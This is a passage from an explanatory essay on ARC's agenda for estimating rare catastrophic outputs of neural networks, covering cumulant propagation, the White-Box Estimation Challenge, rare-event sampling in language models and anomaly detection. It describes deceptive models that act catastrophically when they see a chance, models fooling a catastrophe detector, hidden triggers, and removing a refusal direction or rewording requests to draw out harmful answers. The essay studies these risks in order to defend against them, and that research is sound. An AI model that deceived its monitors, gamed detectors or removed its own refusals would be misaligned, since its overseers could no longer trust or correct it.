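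David Matolcsi, who contributed to the theory behind the paper and later wrote *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, considers the result negative for ARC's approach because the method inspired by ARC's ideas did worse than the baselines. Matolcsi adds that first experiments like these are not conclusive, but nobody should count them as evidence in ARC's favor.

That reading seems right. If anything, the experiment understates sampling's lead, since ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* acknowledges that more advanced sampling methods might have done better than the two Wu and Hilton tried. But QLD is a limited version of ARC's idea. It has to run the model on tens of thousands of inputs, and it uses only the last internal representation and the final set of weights. It doesn't analyze the earlier layers, so its failure is weak evidence about methods that do.

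### The matching sampling principle

ARC adopted its current target, the matching sampling principle, in 2025. To state it in symbols, let $M_\theta$ be a network with weights $\theta$, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of its output over random inputs, and let $T$ be the time that one run takes. Averaging $N$ random runs takes time $NT$ and has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2/N$. Roughly, the principle holds that for any weights $\theta$ there is some advice $\pi$ with which a mechanistic estimator $G$ can also finish in time of about $NT$ and achieve

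$$\big(G(\theta, \pi, N) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(x)]\big)^2 \lesssim \frac{\sigma^2}{N}.$$

In plain words, trying inputs at random should never beat working out what to examine, provided that the estimator has the right information about how the network came to be. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, illustrate how bold this is with two chess-playing networks. If the principle is true, someone could estimate how often one beats the other without having them play, by reasoning from the rules of chess and the strengths and weaknesses of their strategies. (The first author is Wilson Wu; the Wu of Wu and Hilton is Gabriel Wu.)

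An estimator that always answers zero can meet this standard for rare events when the budget is small, but the principle still gives ARC something to measure. ARC says the change of target led to its main result so far, which is about random networks and needs no advice.

### Beating sampling on wide random networks

Wu and colleagues study multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Each network has $L$ hidden layers of width $n$, meaning $n$ neurons per layer. The weights are drawn independently from a bell curve with variance $2/n$, and the inputs also follow a bell curve. The algorithm receives a particular network's weights and must estimate its average output over these inputs. Most earlier theory of wide networks instead describes how the output for a fixed input varies across random draws of the weights.

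The basic algorithm is still cumulant propagation, but the obvious version doesn't compete with sampling. The formula for passing covariances through a nonlinear function is an infinite sum over powers of the covariance, which the algorithm has to cut off somewhere. For two different neurons the covariance is typically around $1/\sqrt{n}$, so in a wide network the higher powers are tiny. But a neuron's covariance with itself, its variance, doesn't shrink with width, so cutting off the sum for variances leaves an error that persists at any width. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate the variances separately, along with the corresponding terms at higher orders. If the highest order they track is odd, they also keep one number that summarizes the next order. When they removed these two refinements, the error stopped falling as the networks grew wider.

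With the refinements, tracking cumulants up to order $K$ gives a squared error proportional to $1/n^K$. Doubling the width cuts the error to a quarter for $K=2$ and to an eighth for $K=3$. The fastest version also stores the cumulants in a compressed form. To reach a squared error of $\varepsilon^2$, the two approaches take time in proportion to

$$\text{sampling: } \frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad \text{cumulant propagation: } \frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

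The saving is a factor of the width, up to constants. The proof assumes a fixed depth as the width grows, polynomial nonlinear functions, and a small required error ($\varepsilon^2$ at most of order $1/n^2$).

The experiments agree with the proof, although they use ReLU networks, which it doesn't cover. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the best versions beat sampling across computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases they reached the same error with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. With two hidden layers, the advantage was around a thousandfold. These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, which ARC attributes to code that hasn't been seriously optimized.

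To test estimation of rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a check of whether the value exceeds 3, so that the average output is a probability. They gave third-order cumulant propagation about as much arithmetic as 5,695 random runs. With that budget, sampling is worse than estimating zero once the probability drops below about one in 5,700. At probabilities around two in a million, cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30%, far better than the factor of five or nine in the language-model experiment. It was more accurate than the alternatives down to probabilities of about two in a hundred million, below which no method did much better than estimating zero.

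The alternatives included fitting a bell curve to sampled values, much as the simplest of Wu and Hilton's methods does. This was less accurate mainly because it ignores the third and higher cumulants, as in the example of the copied neuron. The comparison left out importance sampling, which searches for the rare event and had done best in the test on language models. The result therefore shows that a mechanistic method can estimate much smaller probabilities than naive sampling or a fitted bell curve can, but not that it can beat a method that searches for the rare event. The 30% is an average over many random networks, so the error for any single one could be larger.

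Because the estimate varies smoothly with the weights, a training process can adjust the weights to change it. Wu and colleagues tried this by training a small network, eight neurons wide, to imitate a random one 16 neurons wide. Training on the mechanistic estimate worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training with a similar amount of arithmetic per step. They suggest this is because training moves the weights away from the random values on which the estimator relies, and because the estimator's errors tend to recur from step to step, whereas sampling errors vary and partly cancel.

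The main weakness on random networks is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error, measured relative to the variance of the output, is at most

$$c_K \left(\frac{L}{n}\right)^K,$$

where $c_K$ is a constant that depends only on $K$. At a fixed width, doubling the depth would then multiply the error by four for $K=2$ and by eight for $K=3$, and their measurements roughly follow this pattern. Sampling's error doesn't grow with depth at all. At width 256 with eight hidden layers, the fourth-order versions already did worse than sampling. Nobody knows whether any mechanistic method can match sampling on random networks as the depth increases without limit. The same question is open for narrow networks when the required error becomes very small.

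### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC ran a public contest on this problem with the platform AIcrowd. When announcing it, ARC admitted that its methods "break down as the depth grows" and said it was very confident that others could improve them. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, though ARC strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

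Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random network and estimates the average value of every neuron in the last layer. AIcrowd compares the estimates with those from a very large sampling run. The score is the squared error multiplied by the share of the computing budget used, with a minimum value set for that share, and lower scores are better. Above that minimum, an entry that halves its squared error by doubling its computation gets the same score.

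The warm-up round used networks 256 neurons wide and eight layers deep. The first main phase raised the depth to 32, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*. By the conjectured formula, this would multiply the error of third-order cumulant propagation by 64. The computing budget allowed about 65,000 ordinary runs of the network.

Sampling did better under these conditions. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods of Phase 1 tended to be variations on it. In *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, the contestant jamesrahenry (2026) surveyed the published entries with the help of a language model and found that several leading teams replaced random inputs with a fixed set of 66,048 points, spread very evenly over a sphere in opposite pairs so that many errors cancel. These teams also used the weights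 to reduce computation, for instance by skipping neurons that almost never fire. Their squared errors were around $2 \times 10^{-7}$, compared with about $6.5 \times 10^{-7}$ for the plain sampling that AIcrowd ran for reference.

*Phase 1 Write-Ups, Team Puffi* describes entries of both kinds, which allows an unusually direct comparison. The sampling-free entry starts from ARC's third-order algorithm and adds a compressed version of the fourth-order cumulants, with some coefficients fitted to example networks. jamesrahenry reports that it cut the error of ARC's algorithm by 77% on a common set of 30 networks. Its error was still 7.94 times that of the evenly spread points. The error of ARC's unmodified algorithm would have been about 35 times that of the points.

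*Variance reduction beats closure refinement* reports a similar experience. The project began with an estimator based on covariances, which lost to naive sampling, and then switched to an improved form of sampling that scored 23 times better.

After AIcrowd's final rescoring of Phase 1, the top entry on the public board had an error about one fifth that of the evenly spread points. Its author had not published the method by the August census, so the finding that sampling won applies only to entries whose methods were published. The top entry may have worked differently.

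The write-ups also show how the sampling-free methods go wrong. According to jamesrahenry's summary, one contestant found that 95% of the error at each layer was carried over from the layer before. Small early errors therefore spread through the whole network, and correcting each layer independently can remove little of the total. Another contestant gave an estimator the true means and covariances at every layer, but its squared error still didn't fall below $8.1 \times 10^{-7}$. The remaining error comes from dropping the higher-order statistics, so tracking means and covariances more accurately can't remove it.

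Part of the error has a consistent direction. *Characterizing a systematic scale bias in the Gaussian-closure estimator* reports that multiplying a Gaussian-based method's estimates by one constant cuts the squared error to about a third. The constant is about 0.992 in the census, which suggests the uncorrected estimates ran slightly high. None of the other low-compute corrections tested in the write-up helped at depth 32.

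Whether a sampling-free method beats sampling depends on the network's shape and the compute budget. jamesrahenry compared a low-compute analytic estimator with plain sampling at five widths and seven depths, allowing each the same small amount of arithmetic. At width 64 the analytic method lost its advantage before depth 24, while at width 1,024 it kept it to depth 48 or beyond. At the Phase 1 shape the two were about equal. This budget allowed only about 512 sampling runs, so sampling's errors were large. The full Phase 1 budget allowed over a hundred times as many runs, which reduces sampling's error in proportion, but the analytic estimator cannot use the extra compute.

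For Phase 2, AIcrowd made the networks four times as wide and half as deep, with 16 layers of 1,024 neurons each. The organizers did this "to make cumulant-propagation-style methods more competitive". The depth-to-width ratio $L/n$ fell by a factor of eight, so the conjectured error for $K=3$ fell by a factor of about 500.

The change had the intended effect. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a third-order cumulant method that ranked around tenth on the public board in September. It scored about $5.4 \times 10^{-9}$, about 200 times better than pure sampling, which scored roughly $1.2 \times 10^{-6}$. ARC's simpler example program, which tracks only means and covariances, scored $3.9 \times 10^{-7}$, so most of the improvement over sampling came from the third-order statistics and what 504aldo built on them.

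Storing every third-order cumulant for 1,024 neurons would take about a billion numbers. 504aldo's program instead represents them as a sum of contributions, one from each earlier layer, and compresses the older ones. Omitting a single layer's contribution roughly quadrupled the final error, and ignoring lopsidedness at the last layer alone made the error ten times larger. Fourth-order cumulants were impractical to track in full, so the program approximates most of them as a multiple of the covariances, which halved the error. The program does no sampling when it runs, but the multiples come from a fit to eight example networks. The method therefore doesn't meet ARC's strict notion of a mechanistic estimate, which requires every part to be deduced from the weights.

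Phase 2 closed on 17 October 2026. The scores above are from the public board, but the prizes depend on a private re-run with networks no contestant has seen, so the order of the entries could change. A gap of 200 to one is much too large for the re-run to affect the broader comparison. Together, the two phases support ARC's expectation for wide, fairly shallow random networks, but the published entries are evidence against it for narrow, deep ones.

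None of this directly measures performance on rare events, since the contest asks only for average values.

### From random networks to trained ones

The largest model in Wu and Hilton's experiment is difficult mainly because it has been trained, and also because a transformer is more complicated than an MLP. Its shape alone should make it an easy case, since it has four layers and a width of 512, giving it a lower ratio of depth to width than in either phase of the contest.

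Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because their internal values are nearly Gaussian and the most important deviations are of low order. ARC points out that training can make particular high-order relationships important. Suppose training produces ten neurons that each take the value $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, but whose product is always $+1$. Any nine of them behave like independent coin flips, so every cumulant up to the ninth order is the same as for ten independent coins. The connection first appears in the tenth-order cumulant that involves all ten neurons. If a later part of the network responds to the product being $-1$, an estimator that stops at the ninth order will give this event a probability of one half, although the true probability is zero.

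The estimator can't track every group of neurons. 512 neurons form about 22 million groups of three, but about $3 \times 10^{20}$ groups of ten. The estimator would need a way to identify the few that matter, which ARC wants the advice to provide.

Wu and colleagues cite 2022 work in which Fischer and colleagues used only means and covariances to train small networks on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits. They estimated the input statistics from data, separately for each class of image. The work shows that means and covariances can capture enough of a simple task for a network to learn it, but not that they can be used to find a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs.

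ARC compares its plan to a proof by induction. The result on random networks is part of the base case, since every network starts with random weights. The inductive step would be a procedure that updates the advice after each small change training makes to the weights.

Under one proposal, the advice would describe a more structured distribution from which the trained weights look like a random draw. For example, it might specify that certain groups of weights follow a common pattern and that the rest is noise. The estimator could then handle the pattern explicitly and apply the methods for random networks to the noise. Such a description would also be a compressed version of the weights.

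ARC doesn't think the proposal works quite as stated. A network might first pass its own weights through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse, and then use the result in the rest of its computation. The structure that matters might then be visible only in the result, so compressing the original weights would miss it. ARC is still looking for a form of advice that handles such cases, and for a way to produce it during training.

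## What an inaccurate estimator can still be used for

The first estimators for trained networks will probably be wrong by large factors, and nobody will know exactly how large. Such an estimator couldn't certify that a model is safe. It might still rank two models correctly or push training in a good direction, depending on the pattern of its errors.

### Certifying a deployment

Suppose a developer expects ten billion uses of a model and will accept at most a 1% chance of any catastrophe. The probability of catastrophe per use then has to be below about $10^{-12}$. The developer can rely on an estimate of $10^{-14}$ only if there is good reason to think that the estimator is never more than 100 times too low. A safety claim therefore needs an upper bound on the probability, or at least an estimator whose worst error has been measured.

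The estimator's error is hard to measure because the events are too rare to count. A developer could plant failures of known frequency, for example by training a model to misbehave when it reads one particular 12-digit number, and then test the estimator on random 12-digit numbers. The correct estimate would be $10^{-12}$. But accuracy on planted failures is only weak evidence of accuracy on natural ones, which may work differently inside the network.

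High estimates are easier to check than low ones. If the estimator returns $10^{-4}$, the developer can run the model 100,000 times and should see about ten failures if the estimate is right. No comparable test can confirm an estimate of $10^{-14}$. An unreliable estimator's high estimates can therefore still be worth following up, even if its low ones are of little use.

### Comparing two models

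An inaccurate estimator can still compare two models if its errors are similar for both. For example, if its estimates are 100 times too low for each model, it still ranks them correctly and gets the ratio between them right.

An estimator's errors may differ between models, which can make it rank them wrongly. Suppose model A fails with probability $10^{-5}$, but the estimator has found ways of failing that account for only 1% of this probability, so it returns $10^{-7}$. Model B fails with probability $10^{-6}$, and the estimator has found every way it can fail, so it returns $10^{-6}$. A developer relying on these estimates would choose A, which is ten times as likely to fail. The errors are most likely to be similar when the models are closely related, such as two versions saved a few days apart in the same training run.

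ARC argues that even very inaccurate estimates could distinguish a deceptive model from a harmless one. Catastrophic actions are so complicated that a harmless model would almost never take one by chance, whereas a deceptive model will take one whenever it wrongly identifies an opportunity to do so. If the two probabilities were $10^{-40}$ and $10^{-12}$, an estimator could be wrong by a factor of a billion in either direction on each model and still give the deceptive model the higher estimate.

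The argument has merit, but wrongly assuming independence can produce errors larger than that gap, as in the earlier example of 20 features. The errors are also unlikely to be similar here, because a deceptive model contains the kind of structure that an incomplete analysis would miss. Its estimate is therefore the one most likely to be too low.

### Training against the estimate

An estimator can be numerically wrong and still provide a useful training signal. Its estimate must fall when the danger falls, and changes to the model that lower the estimate must also reduce the danger. ARC's whole plan depends on using an estimator this way.

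ARC wants to record a model's structure as it forms during training, because the finished weights may be unreadable. Most cryptographers believe indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This means scrambling programs so that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two programs that compute the same thing. If a model's weights were scrambled like this, analyzing them after training would be hopeless, but an observer who had watched the structure form might still know what it was.

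The record then has to become advice, perhaps in the compressed form described earlier. ARC illustrates this with AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without human games. In principle, the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine the whole network. That description is very short but takes enormous computation to unpack, so the advice might be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before. ARC says it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type, and that continued failure to find good toy examples would be "a huge red flag".

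The estimator then uses the advice to calculate a probability, which training pushes down while a search over input distributions pushes it up.

The potential benefit is large because a model in ordinary training learns only from the events it samples. Suppose a developer assigns a loss of a billion to a very harmful event with a probability of $10^{-9}$. The event then contributes 1 to the model's average loss, which may be more than everything else combined. A training run of ten million examples has a 99% chance of never including the event, and would then do nothing to prevent it. Training on a mechanistic estimate could account for the event from the start. ARC expects models trained this way to generalize very differently, even if the method is no more efficient overall. So far, ARC has tried this only on small networks that imitate random ones.

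Optimizing against an inaccurate estimator is dangerous because it favors options that the errors make look better than they are. Even simple selection has this effect. Suppose a developer estimates the risk of 1,000 equally dangerous models and picks the one with the lowest estimate. If the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten, the chosen model's estimate will typically be more than 1,000 times too low, even though the estimates are right on average on that scale.

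Gradient descent, the usual training method, is a much stronger search, since it adjusts every weight in whatever direction lowers the number. Consider an estimator that multiplies the probabilities of three conditions, as in the example of the engineering assistant. At first each has a probability of $10^{-3}$ and they are independent, so the estimate of $10^{-9}$ is correct. Training might then produce a model in which each condition has a probability of $10^{-4}$ but all three always occur together:

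| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Each condition | $10^{-3}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
| Estimate | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-12}$ |
| True probability | $10^{-9}$ | $10^{-4}$ |

The estimate has fallen a thousandfold while the danger has grown by a factor of 100,000. Training could instead lower the estimate by removing the behavior. But if the behavior helps the model score well on its main task, training will tend to keep it and change only what the estimator can detect. The more accurate the estimator was before training, the more the developer is likely to trust it afterwards, even though it has become much less accurate.

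ARC recognizes this and says its plan requires an "adversarially robust estimator". It hopes that advice updated at every step would describe the new connection between the conditions as soon as training created it. An estimator with gaps doesn't have that protection. A developer could use one for a limited amount of training and then check the result with a method that played no part in the training, such as importance sampling. However, the developer would learn only about failures that the second method can find.

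Training can exploit the catastrophe detector's blind spots in the same way. *A Mike's-Eye View* calls the choice of training target the most neglected part of ARC's agenda. It points out that a model can win approval by making the world better or by persuading its user that the world is better, and that telling the two apart is a separate technical problem.

### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year, doubts that the model contains the information an estimator needs. Suppose a model becomes dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two out of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is $8 \times 10^{-12}$. But people who write unkind things may also be careless about the truth. If the properties overlap as much as the engineering assistant's three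 conditions did, the probability is $2 \times 10^{-6}$, or 250,000 times higher. The 10,000 samples would probably not include a prompt with all three. The correlation comes from how people write, so even a perfect analysis of the weights might not reveal it.

ARC replies that the estimator needs only the information the model has. If the weights encode the fact that unkind prompts are often untrue, the explanation should capture it, and otherwise the estimator doesn't need it. Matolcsi finds this reasonable but thinks it gives up on ordinary misbehavior, such as a chatbot that turns hostile after an odd prompt. The chatbot has no information about how often it will receive such prompts, so an estimator limited to the chatbot's information can't estimate how often the chatbot will turn hostile.

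Matolcsi also never found out what "knowing as much as the model" means. It could mean knowing the probability that a scheming model assigns to getting a chance to act. But then the task is to read that belief from the model, and it isn't clear why calculating distributions layer by layer would help.

ARC's more recent proposal, to learn about the inputs from samples, answers part of the objection. For example, if inputs follow a bell curve with a known spread and an unknown mean, the estimator can use the samples to estimate the mean and then calculate the model's average output. According to ARC, this is more accurate than running the model on the same samples and averaging the outputs. But the method relies on knowing the shape of the distribution, and for Matolcsi's three properties the shape of the tail is uncertain.

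Another objection is that a distribution containing the trigger may be hard to find. Hilton suggested randomizing the details that testers can't get right. Matolcsi thinks it is very hard to describe a complex distribution whose samples all look realistic, and harder still to guess that a model will misbehave somewhere in it when nobody can name a single bad input. When an audience member raised a similar doubt, Hilton answered that every kind of adversarial training requires coming up with plausible situations.

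In ordinary adversarial training, the developer can confirm each success by looking at the model's output, but in a search over distributions, the developer has only the estimate to go by. The search will therefore turn up distributions on which the estimate is much too high as well as ones that are really dangerous, and the developer may have no quick way to tell them apart.

Matolcsi's hardest case, taken from Christiano, is a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Checking proposed factors takes almost no time, but finding them is far beyond ordinary computers. If testers tried random primes of the right size, each guess would have a chance of about $10^{-305}$ of being a factor, so even a perfect estimate would add practically nothing to the training signal. Training on the logarithm of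 the estimate would give tiny probabilities more weight, but any other route to catastrophe, or the slightest error in the estimator, would still far outweigh a contribution of $10^{-305}$.

In *Competing with sampling*, ARC responds by allowing distributions that nobody can sample from, much as Hilton suggested. Specifying "the factors of RSA-2048" as the input would raise the probability of catastrophe from almost zero to one. The estimator would have to work out what the model does with two numbers that neither it nor anyone else can write down. This is conceivable because the weights contain both the model's check on the factors and the branch that follows, but Matolcsi knows of no worked-out proposal for doing it.

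All these objections reflect a more basic doubt about whether accurate estimates are possible for realistic behavior. Matolcsi imagines giving ChatGPT ten random English words and estimating the probability that it writes a response of at least a hundred words ending with "I want to kill you". Many strange stories could end that way, and an estimator would have to add up all their probabilities. If ChatGPT can also search the web, the answer depends on what it finds.

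Matolcsi still sees promise in using rough estimates to train models, as long as nobody treats them as real probabilities. This could improve on adversarial training when triggers are too rare or too well hidden for anyone to find an example, and Matolcsi thinks it is worth trying with radically simpler tools than ARC's. Training could still exploit the errors in the estimates, but a developer who based no safety claim on the final number would at least not be misled by it.

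### Rare-event methods on full language models

While ARC worked on random networks, other researchers began estimating the probability of rare outputs from full language models. Most of their methods fix the prompt and estimate how often the model's answer will be harmful. The model's answer to the same prompt varies because a language model normally picks each token at random, according to probabilities it calculates.

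Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, first showed how much a single answer can hide. They gave five models 313 harmful requests, without any of the tricks that attackers use to get around safety training. They compared one answer made of the most likely tokens with 10,000 random answers to the same request, and had another model judge which answers were harmful:

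| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Which model gives harmful answers to more requests can depend on the number of samples per request. The larger Llama model answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5-7B when there were fewer samples, but more once each request had over 1,000. Comparing the models' common failures was therefore a poor guide to their rarer ones.

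To avoid drawing 10,000 answers every time, Angell and colleagues use importance sampling from an unsafe copy of the model. They record its internal values on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests and take the difference between the averages, which gives a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing this direction while the model runs makes harmful answers much more common. If $p(x)$ is the original model's probability of giving answer $x$, $q(x)$ is the unsafe copy's probability, and $h(x)$ is 1 for harmful answers and 0 for others, then the estimate from $k$ answers is

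$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers with enormous weights will dominate the sum. The method therefore blends the two models' token probabilities, or uses the copy to generate only the start of an answer and the original to generate the rest. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chooses the settings.

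The resulting estimates matched those from naive sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near $10^{-4}$. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, on 20 leading questions for each. Its advantage was greater where the behavior was rarer.

There is little data to check estimates below $10^{-4}$ against. An event with a probability of $10^{-4}$ has a 37% chance of not appearing in 10,000 samples, and Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from the accuracy comparison. Their method still returns much smaller estimates. For a request about how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender, it gave $5 \times 10^{-12}$ for Phi-4. Rewording the request to ask for "ways to belittle someone" gave $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$, about 300 million times as high.

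Follow-up sampling confirmed that rewording a request can change how often a model gives a harmful answer. Another language model rewrote each request 25 times, with no instructions to make it more effective. On a subset of 100 requests, the share that drew a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B within 100 tries rose from 11% with the original wording to 61% with the worst rewrite. An accurate probability for one prompt can therefore be almost useless for predicting what users will encounter.

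Angell and colleagues suggest estimating the risk for many prompts and using the results to predict the worst case among new ones. They tried this on 7,725 rewritten requests, using 30% to predict the rest, and their predictions were accurate. But they split the requests randomly, so rewrites of the same request fell on both sides, which made prediction easier than it would be in a real deployment. They also tested only single exchanges and models that don't reason before answering.

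*Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri, 2026) starts from a similar pair of models, Qwen 3 4B and a version with the refusal direction removed, but also uses mixtures of the two. A language model scores every candidate token before picking one, and the method takes a weighted average of the two models' scores, with weight $\alpha$ on the original model and $1 - \alpha$ on the altered one. It measures how often the mixtures comply with a harmful request, starting at an $\alpha$ where they comply about half the time and raising it until no sampled response complies. The logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as $\alpha$ rises, and the method extends that line to $\alpha = 1$ to predict the original model's rate. For example, if the rate were 10% at 0.6, 1% at 0.7 and 0.1% at 0.8, the prediction would be $10^{-5}$.

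The test used harmful requests that the original model never complied with in 100 tries. The method had to identify which of these the model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries. It did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer samples, and it did better than importance sampling.

This measure depends only on how the method ranks the requests, so the score would have been the same if every estimate had been 1,000 times too high. The result is good evidence for the use that needs only similar errors, but weak evidence about the probabilities themselves. The importance-sampling baseline drew its samples from the fully altered model, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues found important, so their version might have done better. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

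*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, takes a different approach and extrapolates across prompts. It uses a small test to estimate how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger deployment will be. The researchers measure the probability of a bad output for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and extend the trend. The logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink in magnitude by a constant factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. If the highest probability were $10^{-8}$ among 100 prompts and $10^{-4}$ among 1,000, the forecast would be $10^{-2}$ for 10,000 prompts and $10^{-1}$ for 100,000.

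The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 prompts for each. When it used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. Across all settings, 72% were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is far better than the 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the test prompts, but still much too often for a safety claim.

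Jones and colleagues also tested whether the forecasts could help a tester with a fixed budget choose between generating more attacks with a cheap model and fewer with a better one. Following the forecasts led to the more effective option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the option that won more often. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

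Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because calculating this takes a single run. The method of Angell and colleagues could estimate the probability of any harmful answer instead. A more serious limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test prompts and the deployment prompts from the same source. Their forecasts cover an increase of up to three orders of magnitude in the number of prompts, but not a change in the kind of prompt, so a model that gives harmful answers only from 2032 onward would pass the tests.

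### Partial success or rival

Whether these results count in favor of rare-output estimation depends on how broadly the program is defined. They address ARC's formal problem, with an automated judge in place of the catastrophe detector, and the methods work on models with billions of parameters. Hilton has said that black-box methods would be useful even if they fail in the worst case. By that standard the program has already partly succeeded, and developers can now use the results to find prompts that need attention.

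These methods are not evidence for ARC's theory. Each assumes that unobserved behavior resembles behavior already observed, whether in a steered copy, a mixture of two models, or the ten worst prompts in a test. ARC's definition of a mechanistic estimate rules out this assumption, which also limits what the methods can find. Removing the refusal direction works because developers already know about refusal and know that it suppresses harmful answers. Nobody could make the corresponding change for a hidden plan without already knowing something about the plan.

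For everyday uses, these sampling methods compete with mechanistic estimators and currently work better. They also raise the standard that ARC has to meet, since Hilton wants mechanistic estimators to outperform every sampling method, including importance sampling. But two of these methods rely on the refusal direction, which came from research on models' internal values and explains only a small part of how a model decides what to answer. That partial knowledge was enough to make a rare event common, so that sampling could be used to estimate its probability.

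### Detecting unusual reasons

ARC hopes that its explanations will also support mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. Suppose the catastrophe detector approves nearly all of an engineering assistant's designs because they are harmless, but then approves one because the assistant worded the description to mislead the detector. The explanation for the ordinary approvals doesn't cover this one, even though the verdict is the same.

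*Competing with sampling* presents this as a remedy for a detector that a clever model can fool. The developer would first make the detector good enough that the assistant could fool it only by deliberately working out how. The developer would then use ARC's tools to explain why the detector normally does not fire. Training would reward the assistant only when the detector does not fire for that same reason, so deliberately fooling it would no longer be rewarded.

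Anomaly detection doesn't require a probability, so an error of a factor of a million wouldn't matter in itself. The RSA-2048 trigger doesn't cause the same difficulty either, because the detector can check how the model responds once the factors arrive. Matolcsi has more hope for this line of work than for rare-output estimation, and thinks it could at least yield some useful techniques for spotting anomalies.

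The explanation still has to be fairly complete. If it failed to cover 1% of ordinary behavior, a model used a million times a day would set off 10,000 false alarms a day. Loosening the definition of "the same reason" would reduce the false alarms but might let the deception through.

Nobody can currently say precisely what "the same reason" means. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, no one has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, let alone produced serious evidence for it. The post says "I can't even begin to articulate how MAD [mechanistic anomaly detection] would work" and that the topic is mostly set aside for now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help define training goals in terms of the causes of a model's behavior, but says that ARC has spent little time on this recently because finding explanations at all is probably the main obstacle.

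## How much of a network interpretability has explained since 2022

ARC's plans depend on explanations of trained networks that nobody yet knows how to produce automatically. Interpretability researchers have been producing partial explanations by hand and, more recently, with learned tools, and some have measured how much those explanations leave out.

### Circuits, neurons and features up to 2024

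In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit in GPT-2, an early language model, that completes sentences like "After Ana and Tom sat down, Tom handed the menu to". The circuit picks out the name that occurs only once, so the model continues with "Ana". Other researchers found circuits for choosing a plausible end year for a time span, for documenting code and for forming acronyms. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) still uses these four as reference circuits when testing newer methods.

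Each of these circuits covers one narrow behavior. Explaining a whole network this way requires a unit of analysis that can be interpreted throughout the network. Single neurons seemed unsuitable because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) described a neuron in an image model that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

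In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two early results, both from 2023. In Anthropic's study of a one-layer language model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14, meaning the rater had no idea what it did. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started could interpret about 1.7% of neurons by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders and related tools, which look for features spread over many neurons.

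### Scoring an explanation

Wang and colleagues wanted a circuit to be complete and minimal as well as faithful, criteria that *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) still applies. Roughly, a complete circuit contains everything the network uses for the behavior, and a minimal one contains nothing else. Researchers check this by switching parts of the network off. For a prompt that a model completes with "eat", *Sparse Transformer* (2026) defines faithfulness $F$ and completeness $C$ as

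$$F = \frac{P_{\text{circuit}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}, \qquad C = \frac{P_{\text{ablated}}(\text{eat})}{P_{\text{full}}(\text{eat})}.$$

Here $P_{\text{full}}$ is the probability that the intact model gives "eat", $P_{\text{circuit}}$ is the probability with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero, and $P_{\text{ablated}}$ is the probability with only the circuit's neurons set to zero. A perfect circuit has $F=1$ and $C=0$. The circuit for "eat" has 11 neurons, with $F=0.95$ and $C=0.2$. If the intact model gave "eat" a probability of 60%, the 11 neurons alone would give it 57%, and the model without them would still give it 12%.

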